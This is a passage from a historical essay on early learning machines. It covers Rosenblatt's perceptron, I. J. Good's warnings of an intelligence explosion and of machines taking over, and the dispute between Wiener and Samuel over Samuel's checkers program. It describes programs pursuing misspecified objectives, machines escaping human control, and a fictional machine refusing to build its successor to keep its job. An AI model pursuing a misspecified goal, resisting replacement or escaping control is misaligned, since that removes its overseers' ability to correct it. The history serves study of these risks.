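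- If the pictures are random patterns with nothing in common, the machine can memorise some of them but cannot generalise. Its answers to new patterns are no better than chance, and its memory for old ones gets worse as the number it has to learn grows.
- Generalization works only if two pictures of the same class share more association units than would be expected by chance, and two pictures of different classes share fewer. If this condition fails, the machine may do no better than chance and is likely to give the wrong class's response.
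- If some classes have more examples than others, the alpha system does considerably worse and the beta system becomes unreliable, because large accumulated values magnify small accidental differences. The gamma system copes better.
- The machine cannot handle relations. It might learn to name the colour of an object on the left, but "Name the object left of the square" would generally be too difficult. Rosenblatt compared this weakness to the behaviour of patients with brain damage, and thought that overcoming it would take a system more advanced in principle than the perceptron.

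Rosenblatt also presented the way a perceptron stores memories as an advantage. It keeps no copies of what it has seen, only changes in the strength of its signals, and any one memory may be spread over a large part of the machine. Damage to some of the units therefore causes a slight general decline instead of wiping out a particular memory. But Rosenblatt also wrote that nobody could reconstruct the original pictures from the memory with certainty. An inspector could measure every value in the machine and still not know what it had learned from. Turing had noticed a similar ignorance in the teacher of a learning machine, and neither man was worried by it.

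Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a chapter on the "capabilities and deficiencies" of three-layer perceptrons, and a later chapter returns to the recognition of abstract relations. He therefore treated the perceptron's deficiencies as research problems that further work on perceptrons might solve.

Even the error rates of 1958 are less reliable than they look. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the published version of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, reports that Rosenblatt had spoken the month before at a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Rosenblatt told the meeting that his new mathematics replaced his earlier work, and then that the new mathematics was also incorrect. Good concluded that he "seems to have withdrawn all his theorems". Good heard this second-hand, from John Backus and W. G. Bouricius. Rosenblatt later conceded in the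 preface to his book that the preliminary reports had lacked mathematical rigour, which fits Good's account but is a lesser admission than saying the theorems were false.

The withdrawal also doesn't show that the machine failed. Rosenblatt said that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed all the main predictions. I. J. Good thought the design would have to be judged mainly by experiment, and complained that, as far as he knew, nobody had properly reported the results. He had gathered that a perceptron could distinguish shapes in the left half of its retina from shapes in the right half, and had heard a rumour that it could tell squares from circles.

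Whether this counts as a concern about safety depends on the definition. On Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad view of AI safety, Rosenblatt could count as an early contributor. He asked how often a trained machine would be right about cases it had never seen, gave the answer as a probability, and worked out conditions under which the machine would fail. But he didn't describe any harm that an error might do, and without that his error rates hardly amount to a concern about reliability.

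### Sponsors and uses

The US Navy paid for most of the work. The Office of Naval Research began supporting the project in Buffalo in July 1957 and a second programme at Cornell University in Ithaca in September 1959. Rosenblatt also thanked the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, for help with the Mark I, and the Atomic Energy Commission for access to a computing centre. Rosenblatt (1963), in *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2*, listed a National Science Foundation grant as well as the Navy contract. Until 1977, only US government agencies and their contractors could obtain the Mark I operators' manual without applying to the Navy.

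The Navy also supported a good deal of basic research, so military funding doesn't prove a military purpose. But Rosenblatt was familiar with weapons work. According to the biographical note at the end of the magazine article, he contributed to the design of "weapon control systems", and the article includes types of aircraft among the patterns a perceptron should be able to distinguish.

In the same article, Rosenblatt wrote that perceptrons could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. Joined to an ordinary computer, a perceptron might translate speech from one language into another, or search a library and write abstracts. In the more distant future, he foresaw automatic pilots, automatic navigation and landing systems, and a robot passenger on a spacecraft that could describe and classify places no person had visited. He added that such speculation could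 not really be evaluated yet. The theory was in its infancy, the cost of an association unit had to fall to a few hundredths of what it was, and he did not expect practical applications soon.

The first serious attempt to use the perceptron outside the laboratory was for intelligence work. In the mid-1960s the US National Photographic Interpretation Center, which analysed aerial and satellite photographs, tried to turn Rosenblatt's algorithm into a tool for its photo-interpreters.

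The consequences of an error depend on how the machine is used. If a machine in a psychology laboratory takes a circle for a square, the experimenter records the mistake. If a landing system misreads a runway, people may die, and if a photo-interpreter relies on a machine that takes a school for a barracks, the mistake may lead to an air raid. Rosenblatt's magazine article mentions both the probability of 0.887 and the landing system but doesn't connect them. He had some reason not to, because he expected errors to become rarer as machines grew and thought automatic pilots were well in the future. He also didn't say how reliable a perceptron would have to be before anyone let it land an aircraft.

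### Harm, misuse and control

Neither of the 1958 articles contains a passage on harm, misuse or loss of control, and neither do the preface and opening pages of the 1962 book. No heading in the book's detailed table of contents names a danger. The last chapter's sections on engineering applications and concluding remarks might still include a sentence or two of caution, since their headings are so broad.

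The absence is more significant in the magazine article than in the journal article. Psychologists who read the *Psychological Review* wanted to know whether the theory explained learning, so a discussion of social effects would have been out of place. The magazine article has a section on applications, followed by an account of the obstacles to them. A writer worried about the consequences would most naturally have mentioned them there, but the obstacles Rosenblatt listed were cost, unfinished theory and the need for more experiments. None of these texts can show what he thought privately, or what he may have said in his technical reports and lectures.

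Rosenblatt came closest to discussing control when he boasted, on the first page of the article, that the world was about to see a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He used almost the same words again when he described the perceptron with decaying values. By "control" he meant an experimenter forcing the machine to give particular responses, not the ability to switch it off, though a modern reader may find the boast alarming. He was claiming that the improved perceptron could form its classes without such an experimenter.

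Wiener's warning about learning machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings* had been in print for eight years, but the reference lists of Rosenblatt's two articles contain nothing by Wiener or Turing.

The operators' manual has a short section on "safeguarding", but it is about protecting the experiment from operator error, not about risks from the perceptron. Hay and colleagues advise the operator to check two switches before turning on the power, so that nobody accidentally alters what the machine has learned.

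### The "Frankenstein Monster" headline

The press wrote about danger before Rosenblatt did. After the perceptron was publicly announced in July 1958, a newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Most comparisons of AI to *Frankenstein* are about machines in general or in fiction, but this one was about an actual learning machine, and it appeared about a year after the Navy began paying for the project. The headline is evidence that the theme came readily to a headline writer, but it isn't evidence of what researchers feared.

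In the preface to his book, dated March 1961, Rosenblatt compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and said that headlines like the one in Tulsa were hardly designed to inspire scientific confidence. He listed such coverage as one of three causes of scientists' hostility to his programme. The others were the lack of rigour in his early reports and, perhaps most important in his view, a misunderstanding of what he was trying to do. He complained that the headline had damaged his reputation, but he did not discuss whether a learning machine could be dangerous, even to call the idea absurd.

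Good viewed the publicity more favorably. In the same lecture, now remembered for its forecast about machines that design better machines, he counted the name "perceptron" and the attention it had attracted among Rosenblatt's main contributions, because they had stimulated interest and helped bring in a $100,000 grant.

To correct the misunderstanding, Rosenblatt wrote that a perceptron is "a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". He explained that his programme was mainly meant to investigate the physical structures and principles behind natural intelligence, not to invent devices for artificial intelligence, though inventors were free to apply the results where useful. Given that aim, the absence of warnings is easy to understand, because someone modelling the brain would ask whether the model behaves like a brain and leave the possible effects of a product to its makers.

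The explanation probably has some truth in it. It fits Rosenblatt's training and the journal article, which compares the perceptron with rival theories of learning and hardly mentions practical uses. But he wrote the preface after nearly three years of criticism, when he had good reason to distance himself from engineering claims. Whatever his main interest was, in 1958 he was also advertising an invention. The magazine article of that year opens with the creation of machines with human qualities, long a theme of science fiction, and says that the birth of such a machine is near. It ends with automatic pilots and a robot in space.

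Rosenblatt's *Psychological Review* article, like his book, contains no warning about danger. The journal received the article on 23 April 1958, more than two months before the announcement. Embarrassment over the newspapers and the comparison of his work to Frankenstein's monster may have led him to avoid the subject in the book, but it cannot explain why the article has no warning.

A simpler explanation is that the perceptron did not look dangerous to Rosenblatt, who knew its failings well. It could not find the object to the left of a square, and one version came to give the same answer to everything unless someone trained it. This explanation is a guess, since Rosenblatt never gave it as a reason. It would account for his lack of interest in machines escaping control better than for his lack of interest in errors, because a machine with these weaknesses is more likely to make mistakes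 in use.

Wiener and McCulloch both wrote about the nervous system and both warned of lost jobs, so studying the brain did not in itself keep people from thinking about consequences. Rosenblatt acknowledged McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron as the direct ancestor of his own. In his *Psychological Review* article, he cited "Why the Mind Is in the Head", the essay that contains McCulloch's warning, but only as an example of a brain model built on symbolic logic.

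## Who first linked perceptrons to the loss of human control?

On 17 December 1958, five months after the perceptron was announced, the British statistician I. J. Good told an audience at IBM that intelligent machines might exterminate the human race. He gave this warning at the end of a lecture that was mostly about perceptrons and the brain. IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, printed the text in June 1959.

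### Good and the perceptron

Irving John Good took his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. In May that year he joined the section Turing headed at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Two years later he moved to the group that used Colossus, an early electronic computer, against German teleprinter ciphers. Good told Banks (1996), in *A conversation with I. J. Good*, that he and Turing had discussed the possibility of machine intelligence at Bletchley. By the time of the IBM lecture he worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service.

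In the lecture, Good distinguished two ways of building an intelligent machine. The first, which most researchers of the time used, is to analyse an intelligent activity, such as playing chess, and write a program that does it. The second is to imitate the brain, and Good pointed out that people might copy the brain's structure without understanding it. He saw Rosenblatt's project as an attempt at the second.

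Good was not much impressed by Rosenblatt's results. He credited Rosenblatt with a good name and a lot of publicity, and believed that Rosenblatt had withdrawn his theorems. But he thought the mathematics was worth another attempt, because a few correct theorems would save many experiments, and he wanted mathematicians to join in. He also supported the people writing chess and geometry programs. His warning was therefore about what such research might lead to in a few decades, and he did not suggest that the perceptron of 1958 was dangerous.

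### The argument of the lecture

Good defined learning for an organization that has an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it. The organization learns if it changes the procedure, based on experience, in a way that tends to improve it. Good called the method for making these changes a procedure of type II. Experience may improve this method too, which he called learning of type II. For example, a perceptron that found itself a better training rule would have learned to learn. Good thought there could be even higher levels.

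Good then asked how a machine might improve without a teacher. He suggested that it could reward itself each time it detected a better way to classify its experiences, by reinforcing whatever it had just done. He compared this to the pleasure a child takes in understanding things. But the machine would need a way to test whether a new classification was better. If the things to be classified are points that fall into clusters, statisticians can calculate how well a classification separates them. Good admitted that a test for more general cases was hard to find. He proposed that the machine should favour simple hypotheses, and thought that even a poor measure of simplicity would be much better than none.

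Good expected that efficient intelligent machines would eventually combine a general-purpose computer with networks that had partly random connections, like the perceptron's. The computer would do the kinds of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the networks would do the rest. He compared this to the division between the conscious and the unconscious mind.

The warning takes up one short paragraph near the end. Good wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would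 be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

He thought it more likely than not that people would build a really useful artificial brain within a century. If they did, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1988.

At the end of the lecture, Good suggested that an artificial brain would probably not be of much use until it was close to a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Programs that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers could be useful before then, so he considered work on them especially important. This work would lengthen the transition and "give human beings a chance to adapt".

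This proposal about which research to favour is the closest thing to a safety policy in the lecture. Good did not consider that the same research might also bring the explosion nearer. By his own account, the computer would be half of the final machine, so better programs for it would help to complete that machine as well as give people time to get used to it.

### How the idea developed

Good had been interested in the subject for years. In a book review in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951), he wrote that a machine might become "a modern oracle" if it was nearly human, or perhaps superhuman. He suggested that a machine would probably become superior to a person when it could program itself. He later cited this review as a source for the intelligence explosion, but it mentions neither an explosion nor any danger. The step from a machine that programs itself to one that designs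 a better machine, which in turn designs a better one, first appears in the IBM text.

In 1962 Good returned to the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, part of a collection of speculative essays that he helped to edit. He described how people might reach the first such machine. He thought the main difficulty was building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People would train the machine as they train a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, and later by talking to it. They could then teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

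In the 1962 piece, Good worried mainly about side effects. He expected the machines to abolish disease and so cause overpopulation, and the cheap robots they designed to put people out of work. If "properly 'motivated'", the machines could also suggest political and economic remedies, and they would need to, to make up for the trouble they had caused. Good answered the objection that a machine can't have motives by pointing out that a homing missile behaves as if it has a motive. But he did not explain how to give a machine the proper motives.

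Good proposed that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join themselves into one. He presented this as a possible route to world government, and did not seem troubled that the machines would make the decision.

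### The ultraintelligent machine

People usually quote the 1965 version, from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction.

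Most of the essay is a theory of how the brain, or a machine like it, stores meanings and memories. It builds on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 argument that an idea corresponds to the activity of a large group of neurons, which he called a cell assembly. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, each of which can belong to many assemblies. In this theory, a person has a conscious thought when an assembly becomes active. As the assembly dies down, some of its subassemblies remain active and help determine which assembly comes next. Good suggested that the meaning of a statement to a listener consists of the subassemblies it leaves active.

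He wanted a machine to work in the same way. He assumed "for definiteness" that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain an artificial neural network, probably a very large one, together with an ordinary computer for the more formal operations. It would learn language from reinforcement, as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning beforehand. He even sketched a rule for the strength of each connection:

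- The strength can take only certain fixed values.
- Each time the connection helps to switch an artificial neuron on or off, there is a small chance that its strength goes up one step.
- If the connection has not been used for some time, there is a small chance that its strength goes down one step.

Good kept the chances small because the machine would otherwise change too quickly to be useful. His ultraintelligent machine was therefore a learning machine with a neural network, although he allowed that the first one might not have such a network.

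The essay is more hopeful than the lecture. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the lecture Good had wanted a longer transition, but in 1965 he looked forward to close cooperation between people and machines by about 1980, partly because its successes would attract large grants. He still thought the outcome might be bad. Starting from a figure of £100,000 million for the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, he suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm on the same scale. He also wrote that the human race might become redundant, and asked whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete machine that could feel pain.

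### A change of mind

Late in life, Good seems to have become much more pessimistic. The evidence is a biographical note he wrote in 1998, when he received an award from the Computer Society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony. Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who quotes from it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

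In the note, which is in the third person, Good recalled his statement that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

Barrat makes some mistakes about Good's life. He gives Good's birth year as 1915 instead of 1916, and writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, which was more than a year after the lecture. But the passage about extinction is a direct quotation from a document Barrat had, and he explains how he got it. The passage is good evidence that Good had come to suspect this by 1998. It doesn't show when Good changed his mind, or that anyone outside his circle knew before Barrat published it.

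### What Good argued and what he assumed

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on itself. If people could design the first one, and it was better at design than they were, it should be able to design something at least as good as itself. He also expected rapid progress, because electronic components would soon work about a million times as fast as neurons and engineers could choose improvements intelligently, whereas evolution was blind and wasteful.

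But an explosion requires gains that stay large and generations that are short. Suppose that the first machine's successor scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability, the next one 5 points higher, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each machine is instead 10% better than the last, ability doubles in a little over seven generations, which would take more than 70 years if each generation needs ten. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but he did not argue that either condition would hold.

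He also gave little support for his estimates of cost. In 1962 he thought that a small percentage increase in cost would turn a machine with a baby's intelligence into a baby Newton. In 1965 he called it "fairly probable" that a machine of ordinary human ability could become ultraintelligent at double the cost, but he gave no calculation. In a note to the 1962 piece, he considered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might become impossible to organize, as happens with some large businesses and countries, but he found other explanations for the limits of human intelligence more convincing. An editor raised another doubt in the same piece, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very intelligent machine would take a long time to solve them.

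Good had much less to offer on control. In his definition of learning, an organization already has an aim, and experience changes only its procedure. The definition therefore doesn't explain where the aim comes from or how to tell whether the machine has the right one. Good discussed at some length what test a machine might use to recognize success at classification, but he suggested none for success at serving human beings. At Bletchley he had insisted that anything nobody has checked is wrong, a rule he called Good's law, but he did not apply it to a machine's aim.

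Good came close to seeing why this would be difficult. In another note to the 1962 piece, he suggested that we should say a machine has made a judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision, and he expected reinforcement to produce such judgements. A machine that people had rewarded for serving them might then have learned something else, and they might be unable to tell. Good didn't draw this conclusion. He took the difficulty of understanding a machine's decision as a sign of real judgement, much as Turing had taken the teacher's ignorance as a sign that training was working.

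Good's remedy was to ask the first machine how to control its successors, but people would have no reason to trust its advice unless it was already docile. He gave no method for making it docile, either in his discussion of the machine's value or in his conclusions. Even a docile first machine might not be enough, because he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones on principles he did not try to guess. He gave no reason to think the machines' aims would survive the redesign.

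Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead. He treated its self-interest as an obstacle to progress and did not ask what else such a machine might refuse to do.

### How far "first" holds

Turing warned in 1951, before Good, that machines might take control, and Wiener had connected this danger with learning even earlier. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Turing's 1950 and 1951 papers before Good's among earlier discussions of the intelligence explosion and its consequences. Von Neumann and McCulloch had also suggested before Good that machines could make better machines. Good knew Turing well and had talked to Wiener, but the reference lists of the lecture and the 1965 essay contain nothing by either man. The 1962 piece cites Turing's 1950 paper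 but not his 1951 talks.

Newspapers had also been quicker. The Tulsa headline about a Frankenstein monster appeared in the summer of 1958, and there may have been others like it. A poem called "Shades of Frankenstein!" appears in *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book of poems made largely from texts by and about Rosenblatt, next to two poems that take their titles from newspaper reports of that July. But referring to Frankenstein doesn't explain how people would lose control.

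Good was the first to link perceptrons to the loss of human control, as far as the known texts show. Muehlhauser (2012) credits him with two new ideas in 1959: that an intelligence explosion could lead from intelligent machines to a dangerous takeover, and that such machines need goals that are friendly to people. Some accounts date the first idea too late. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* gives 1965, six years after IBM printed his lecture.

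The exact date is a little uncertain because the printed text is "based on" the lecture, and Good may have revised it. The wording about an explosion is certain only from June 1959. But the reference list gives one article as due to appear in January 1959, which suggests that he wrote at least part of the text around the time he spoke. A letter or technical report from the months before could still turn up with the same warning.

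The link to perceptrons is also looser than the lecture's title suggests. Good expected networks of this kind to form part of the machine that sets off the explosion, and he still did in 1965. But in his argument, any machine that was good enough at designing machines would set it off, whether or not it had learned that skill. Good had studied perceptrons closely, and he warned about a machine that would probably contain something like one, but he did not argue that training a network was itself dangerous.

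## How did a builder of learning programs answer the warnings?

Good's 1958 lecture was about a machine that nobody had built. A year later, Norbert Wiener pointed to an existing program that had learned to play checkers (draughts) better than its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel did not accept the conclusions Wiener drew from it. Wiener's article appeared in *Science* on 6 May 1960, and Samuel's answer, which he called a refutation, followed there on 16 September.

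### How the checkers program learned

Samuel worked on machine learning in his spare time. He wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and in 1955 finished a version that could learn. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, a July 1959 paper, he distinguished two ways of making a machine learn. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. Samuel, who cited Rosenblatt's perceptron here, thought such networks were a long way from practical use. He preferred the other way, organising a program from the start to learn one particular thing.

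The program chose a move by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring the positions it might reach. It assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that left it worst off, and worked backwards from the scores to find its own best move. The score was a weighted sum, much like the sum inside an artificial neuron:

score = piece advantage + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₆t₁₆

Each t measures how far one side is ahead on some feature of the position, such as freedom to move, and each c is the weight of that feature.

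Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the first, which he called rote learning, the weights stayed fixed and the program stored positions on tape with their scores. Each stored score came from looking three moves ahead, so if the program met that position at the end of another three-move search, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions on the tape, it played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He estimated that a much better middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions.

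In the second kind, the program adjusted the weights. It played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta:

1. Alpha scores the position in front of it and keeps the result.
2. At its next turn, it scores the new position by looking ahead, which gives a more reliable figure.
3. If the new figure is higher, the old score was probably too low. Alpha then gives more weight to the features that counted in its favour and less to those that counted against it. If the new figure is lower, it does the opposite.
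4. A feature that keeps proving a poor guide goes to the bottom of a reserve list of 22, and the one at the top takes its place.
5. Beta keeps the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha wins, Beta takes over Alpha's formula. If Alpha loses too often, usually three times, the program sets Alpha's largest weight to zero to push it out of a dead end.

The program was in effect training its quick judgement of a position to agree with its slower one. It began the first series of 28 games with all the weights equal and played extremely badly. By the third group of seven games, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people were calling it better than average. But the learning was erratic. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program had switched between counting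 them as good and counting them as bad. Poor play by the opponent often threw off the learning. After Samuel made several corrections, the learning was much steadier in a second series.

Samuel's main claim was that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat the person who had programmed it. This was a modest standard, since he was not an expert player. A later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a greatly improved program that still could not outplay masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work nevertheless left the public with the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

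The 1959 paper also describes some early cases of a machine following its instructions without doing what its maker wanted. In one, the program had two kings against one. A player in that position can nearly always win, so every line of play the program examined led to a winning position, and its scoring did not favor a quick win over endless wandering. Samuel fixed this by subtracting a little from the score for each move of delay.

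He also fixed the piece advantage himself so that the program could not change it. If he had reversed its sign, he wrote, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. In a note he described a less obvious problem that the fixed piece advantage also prevented. The program learned by making its earlier scores agree with its later ones. A formula that counted the squares on the board would always give the same score, so its scores would agree perfectly but be useless for choosing a move.

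Samuel presented all of these as points of technique. At worst they led to lost games, and an operator could always restore an earlier state of the program if its learning went wrong.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by challenging the common belief that nothing could come out of a machine that had not been put into it. Many people took this to mean that they could always step in and change what the machine was doing.

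He first countered that learning machines can outdo their makers. He described programs that adjust their weights from a record of past games, and reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play the checkers programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. Their tactics and the weighting behind them were often unforeseen. He concluded that the programs had escaped their maker's "completely effective control".

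Whether Samuel controlled his program depends on what control means. He couldn't predict its moves or outplay it, but he could stop it, reset its weights or rewrite its rules. Losing to a program doesn't prove that it has learned anything, because looking ahead quickly and accurately may be enough to beat a weak player. But because Samuel's program learned, he no longer set the standard it used to evaluate positions.

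Wiener's second step was about speed. He allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build. But if the machine acts faster than they can follow, they may understand it only after the harm is done, like a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. People may also have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because no sense of position reaches the brain.

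From this he concluded, in a passage later writers quote, that if we use a machine we cannot interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener took some of his examples from stories. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. Wiener also used "The Monkey's Paw" again, as he had in 1949. Another example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles. The factory is a good example of a misspecified objective, but it doesn't illustrate the danger of speed well, because the owner could have stopped production at any time in the previous six months if he had looked at his stock.

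Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points and sacrificed everything else, including national survival. The fault would lie in the games people had used to train it, and they might not discover it until the machine was in use.

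Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. He thought that as machines improved, the rule by machines that Samuel Butler had foreseen was coming nearer. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener didn't explain how a machine would acquire wishes. His separate argument about purposes doesn't require machines to have them.

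### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied that the machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will", in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from these by the programmer's rules. So nothing comes out of the machine that has not been put in, he argued, apart from the occasional malfunction, and it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. He added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

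Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, a popular account of the press coverage, quotes a version in which Samuel added the words "Wiener, to the contrary" to the claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. He was thus reasserting the belief that Wiener had begun by attacking.

The claim is true if it means only that the program and the games it has played fully determine its behaviour, and Wiener had no reason to deny that. But it could reassure people only if it also meant that the programmer knows what the behaviour will be, and Samuel's own results show that this is false. He had given the program a list of features without knowing how much they mattered or even, in many cases, whether they were good or bad. Turing had made much the same distinction on the radio in 1951, when he said that people can give an order without knowing its consequences.

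Samuel's denial that machines have a will is more convincing, and it is a fair answer to some of what Wiener wrote. Wiener compared machines to slaves and genies, and referred to the "real tactical intentions" of their operations. Nothing in the checkers program corresponds to a genie's wish to kill the fisherman who frees it. When the program gives up one piece to capture two, it is following Samuel's rules to reach Samuel's aim of winning. Its skill does not show that it wants something for itself or would resist being turned off.

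But the bottle factory has no will either, and it still ruins its owner. He asked for as many bottles as possible and got them, so everything that came out of the factory had been put in. With the phrase "as specified in advance", Samuel treats what a programmer intends and what he writes down as the same thing, but Wiener was warning about cases in which they differ. Give-away checkers is such a case, because a single wrong sign would have produced a program that got steadily better at losing while it followed its instructions exactly and had no will of its own.

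The idea of subsidiary intentions has a similar weakness. Suppose the program first treats a feature as an advantage and later as a drawback. Samuel intended neither judgement, only that the program should learn. If we call the new preference his because his rule produced it, then whatever the program learned would count as his intention, even if it dismayed him, and it would be no comfort that a machine carries out only its programmer's intentions.

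Having to choose between magic and a mechanical view of people is a problem only for readers who find the mechanical view absurd. Wiener evidently didn't, since he wrote a few years later that the program's way of learning was no different in principle from a person's.

The passage does not mention speed, the second step of Wiener's argument. Speed would have been a problem in the nuclear war that Wiener had in mind, but it hardly was in checkers, where the program usually took about 30 seconds per move and anyone could watch the game.

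Samuel and Wiener were closer on responsibility than the tone of their exchange suggests. Samuel later complained that people who shared Wiener's outlook were blaming the computer for human failings, but Wiener himself had written in 1950 that people who hand a decision to a machine remain responsible for it.

### God and Golem, Inc.

Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), a short book based on lectures he gave in 1962. He cited Samuel's 1959 paper and answered the objection that the designer had built in all the machine's intelligence, but he did not mention that Samuel had made this objection in print. Wiener agreed that it was true in one sense. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all of the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble defeating it, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. Wiener also added, as he had not in 1960,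 that Samuel had been able to beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice.

The book explains learning more clearly. Wiener wrote that a system learns if it adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by some criterion of merit. A game-playing machine adjusts its weights. He imagined weighting command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. Suppose one move gains 2 points of command and another gains 1 of command, 2 of mobility and 1 of pieces. The moves score 20 and 18 with the first set of weights, and 18 and 21 with the second. Changing the weights therefore changes how the machine rates the moves and which one it chooses, but the criterion is still winning.

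So learning cannot correct a bad criterion. In checkers the criterion is clear, because nobody doubts who has won. Wiener expected people to apply the same technique to many other activities, and he warned that a clear test of success would often be hard to find. Without one, he wrote, the task resembles the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the Queen keeps changing the rules, and a machine cannot learn a successful policy.

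He thought that automation, and learning automation in particular, would be as literal-minded as magic. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory includes survival. Writing a good definition would require understanding nuclear war, and there were no experts on it because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He also wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was toying with the idea of letting learning machines choose the moment to attack. He offered no evidence for this suspicion.

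In the most practical part of the book, Wiener wrote that people usually get what they want by feedback. They compare the results so far with what they hoped for and turn back if something is wrong. They lose this safeguard if the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He warned that a machine built to pursue goals may not pursue ours unless we take care to design it that way, and that the designer would have to foresee every step.

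Wiener also discussed "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. For example, a pump can be built to empty itself when it breaks down instead of exploding. He thought such devices were useful against dangers that people already understand but of very little value against a danger nobody has recognised.

For tasks without a clear criterion, he suggested putting a person inside the learning process. His example was machine translation. He thought linguists were nowhere near able to write down rules for a good translation. One machine could translate an English text into Danish and another could translate it back, to check that the result matched the original, but he considered this test necessary but not sufficient. He proposed instead that an expert translator act as critic and teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. In time the machine might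 need only an occasional refresher course.

In this proposal Wiener went beyond warning and described a way to train a machine for a purpose that nobody can state exactly. The method works only if the critic can judge the results and has time to do so. Wiener's own 1960 argument implies that no critic could do this for a machine that acts too fast to follow.

### Other replies, and what came of them

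The newspapers reported both sides. Freethink reproduces a headline about Wiener, "Machines That Think Held Evil", and a 1960 headline about IBM experts who saw no threat from electronic brains. IBM sold computers, so it had good reason to calm the public, but Samuel seems to have meant what he said. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for social scientists, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

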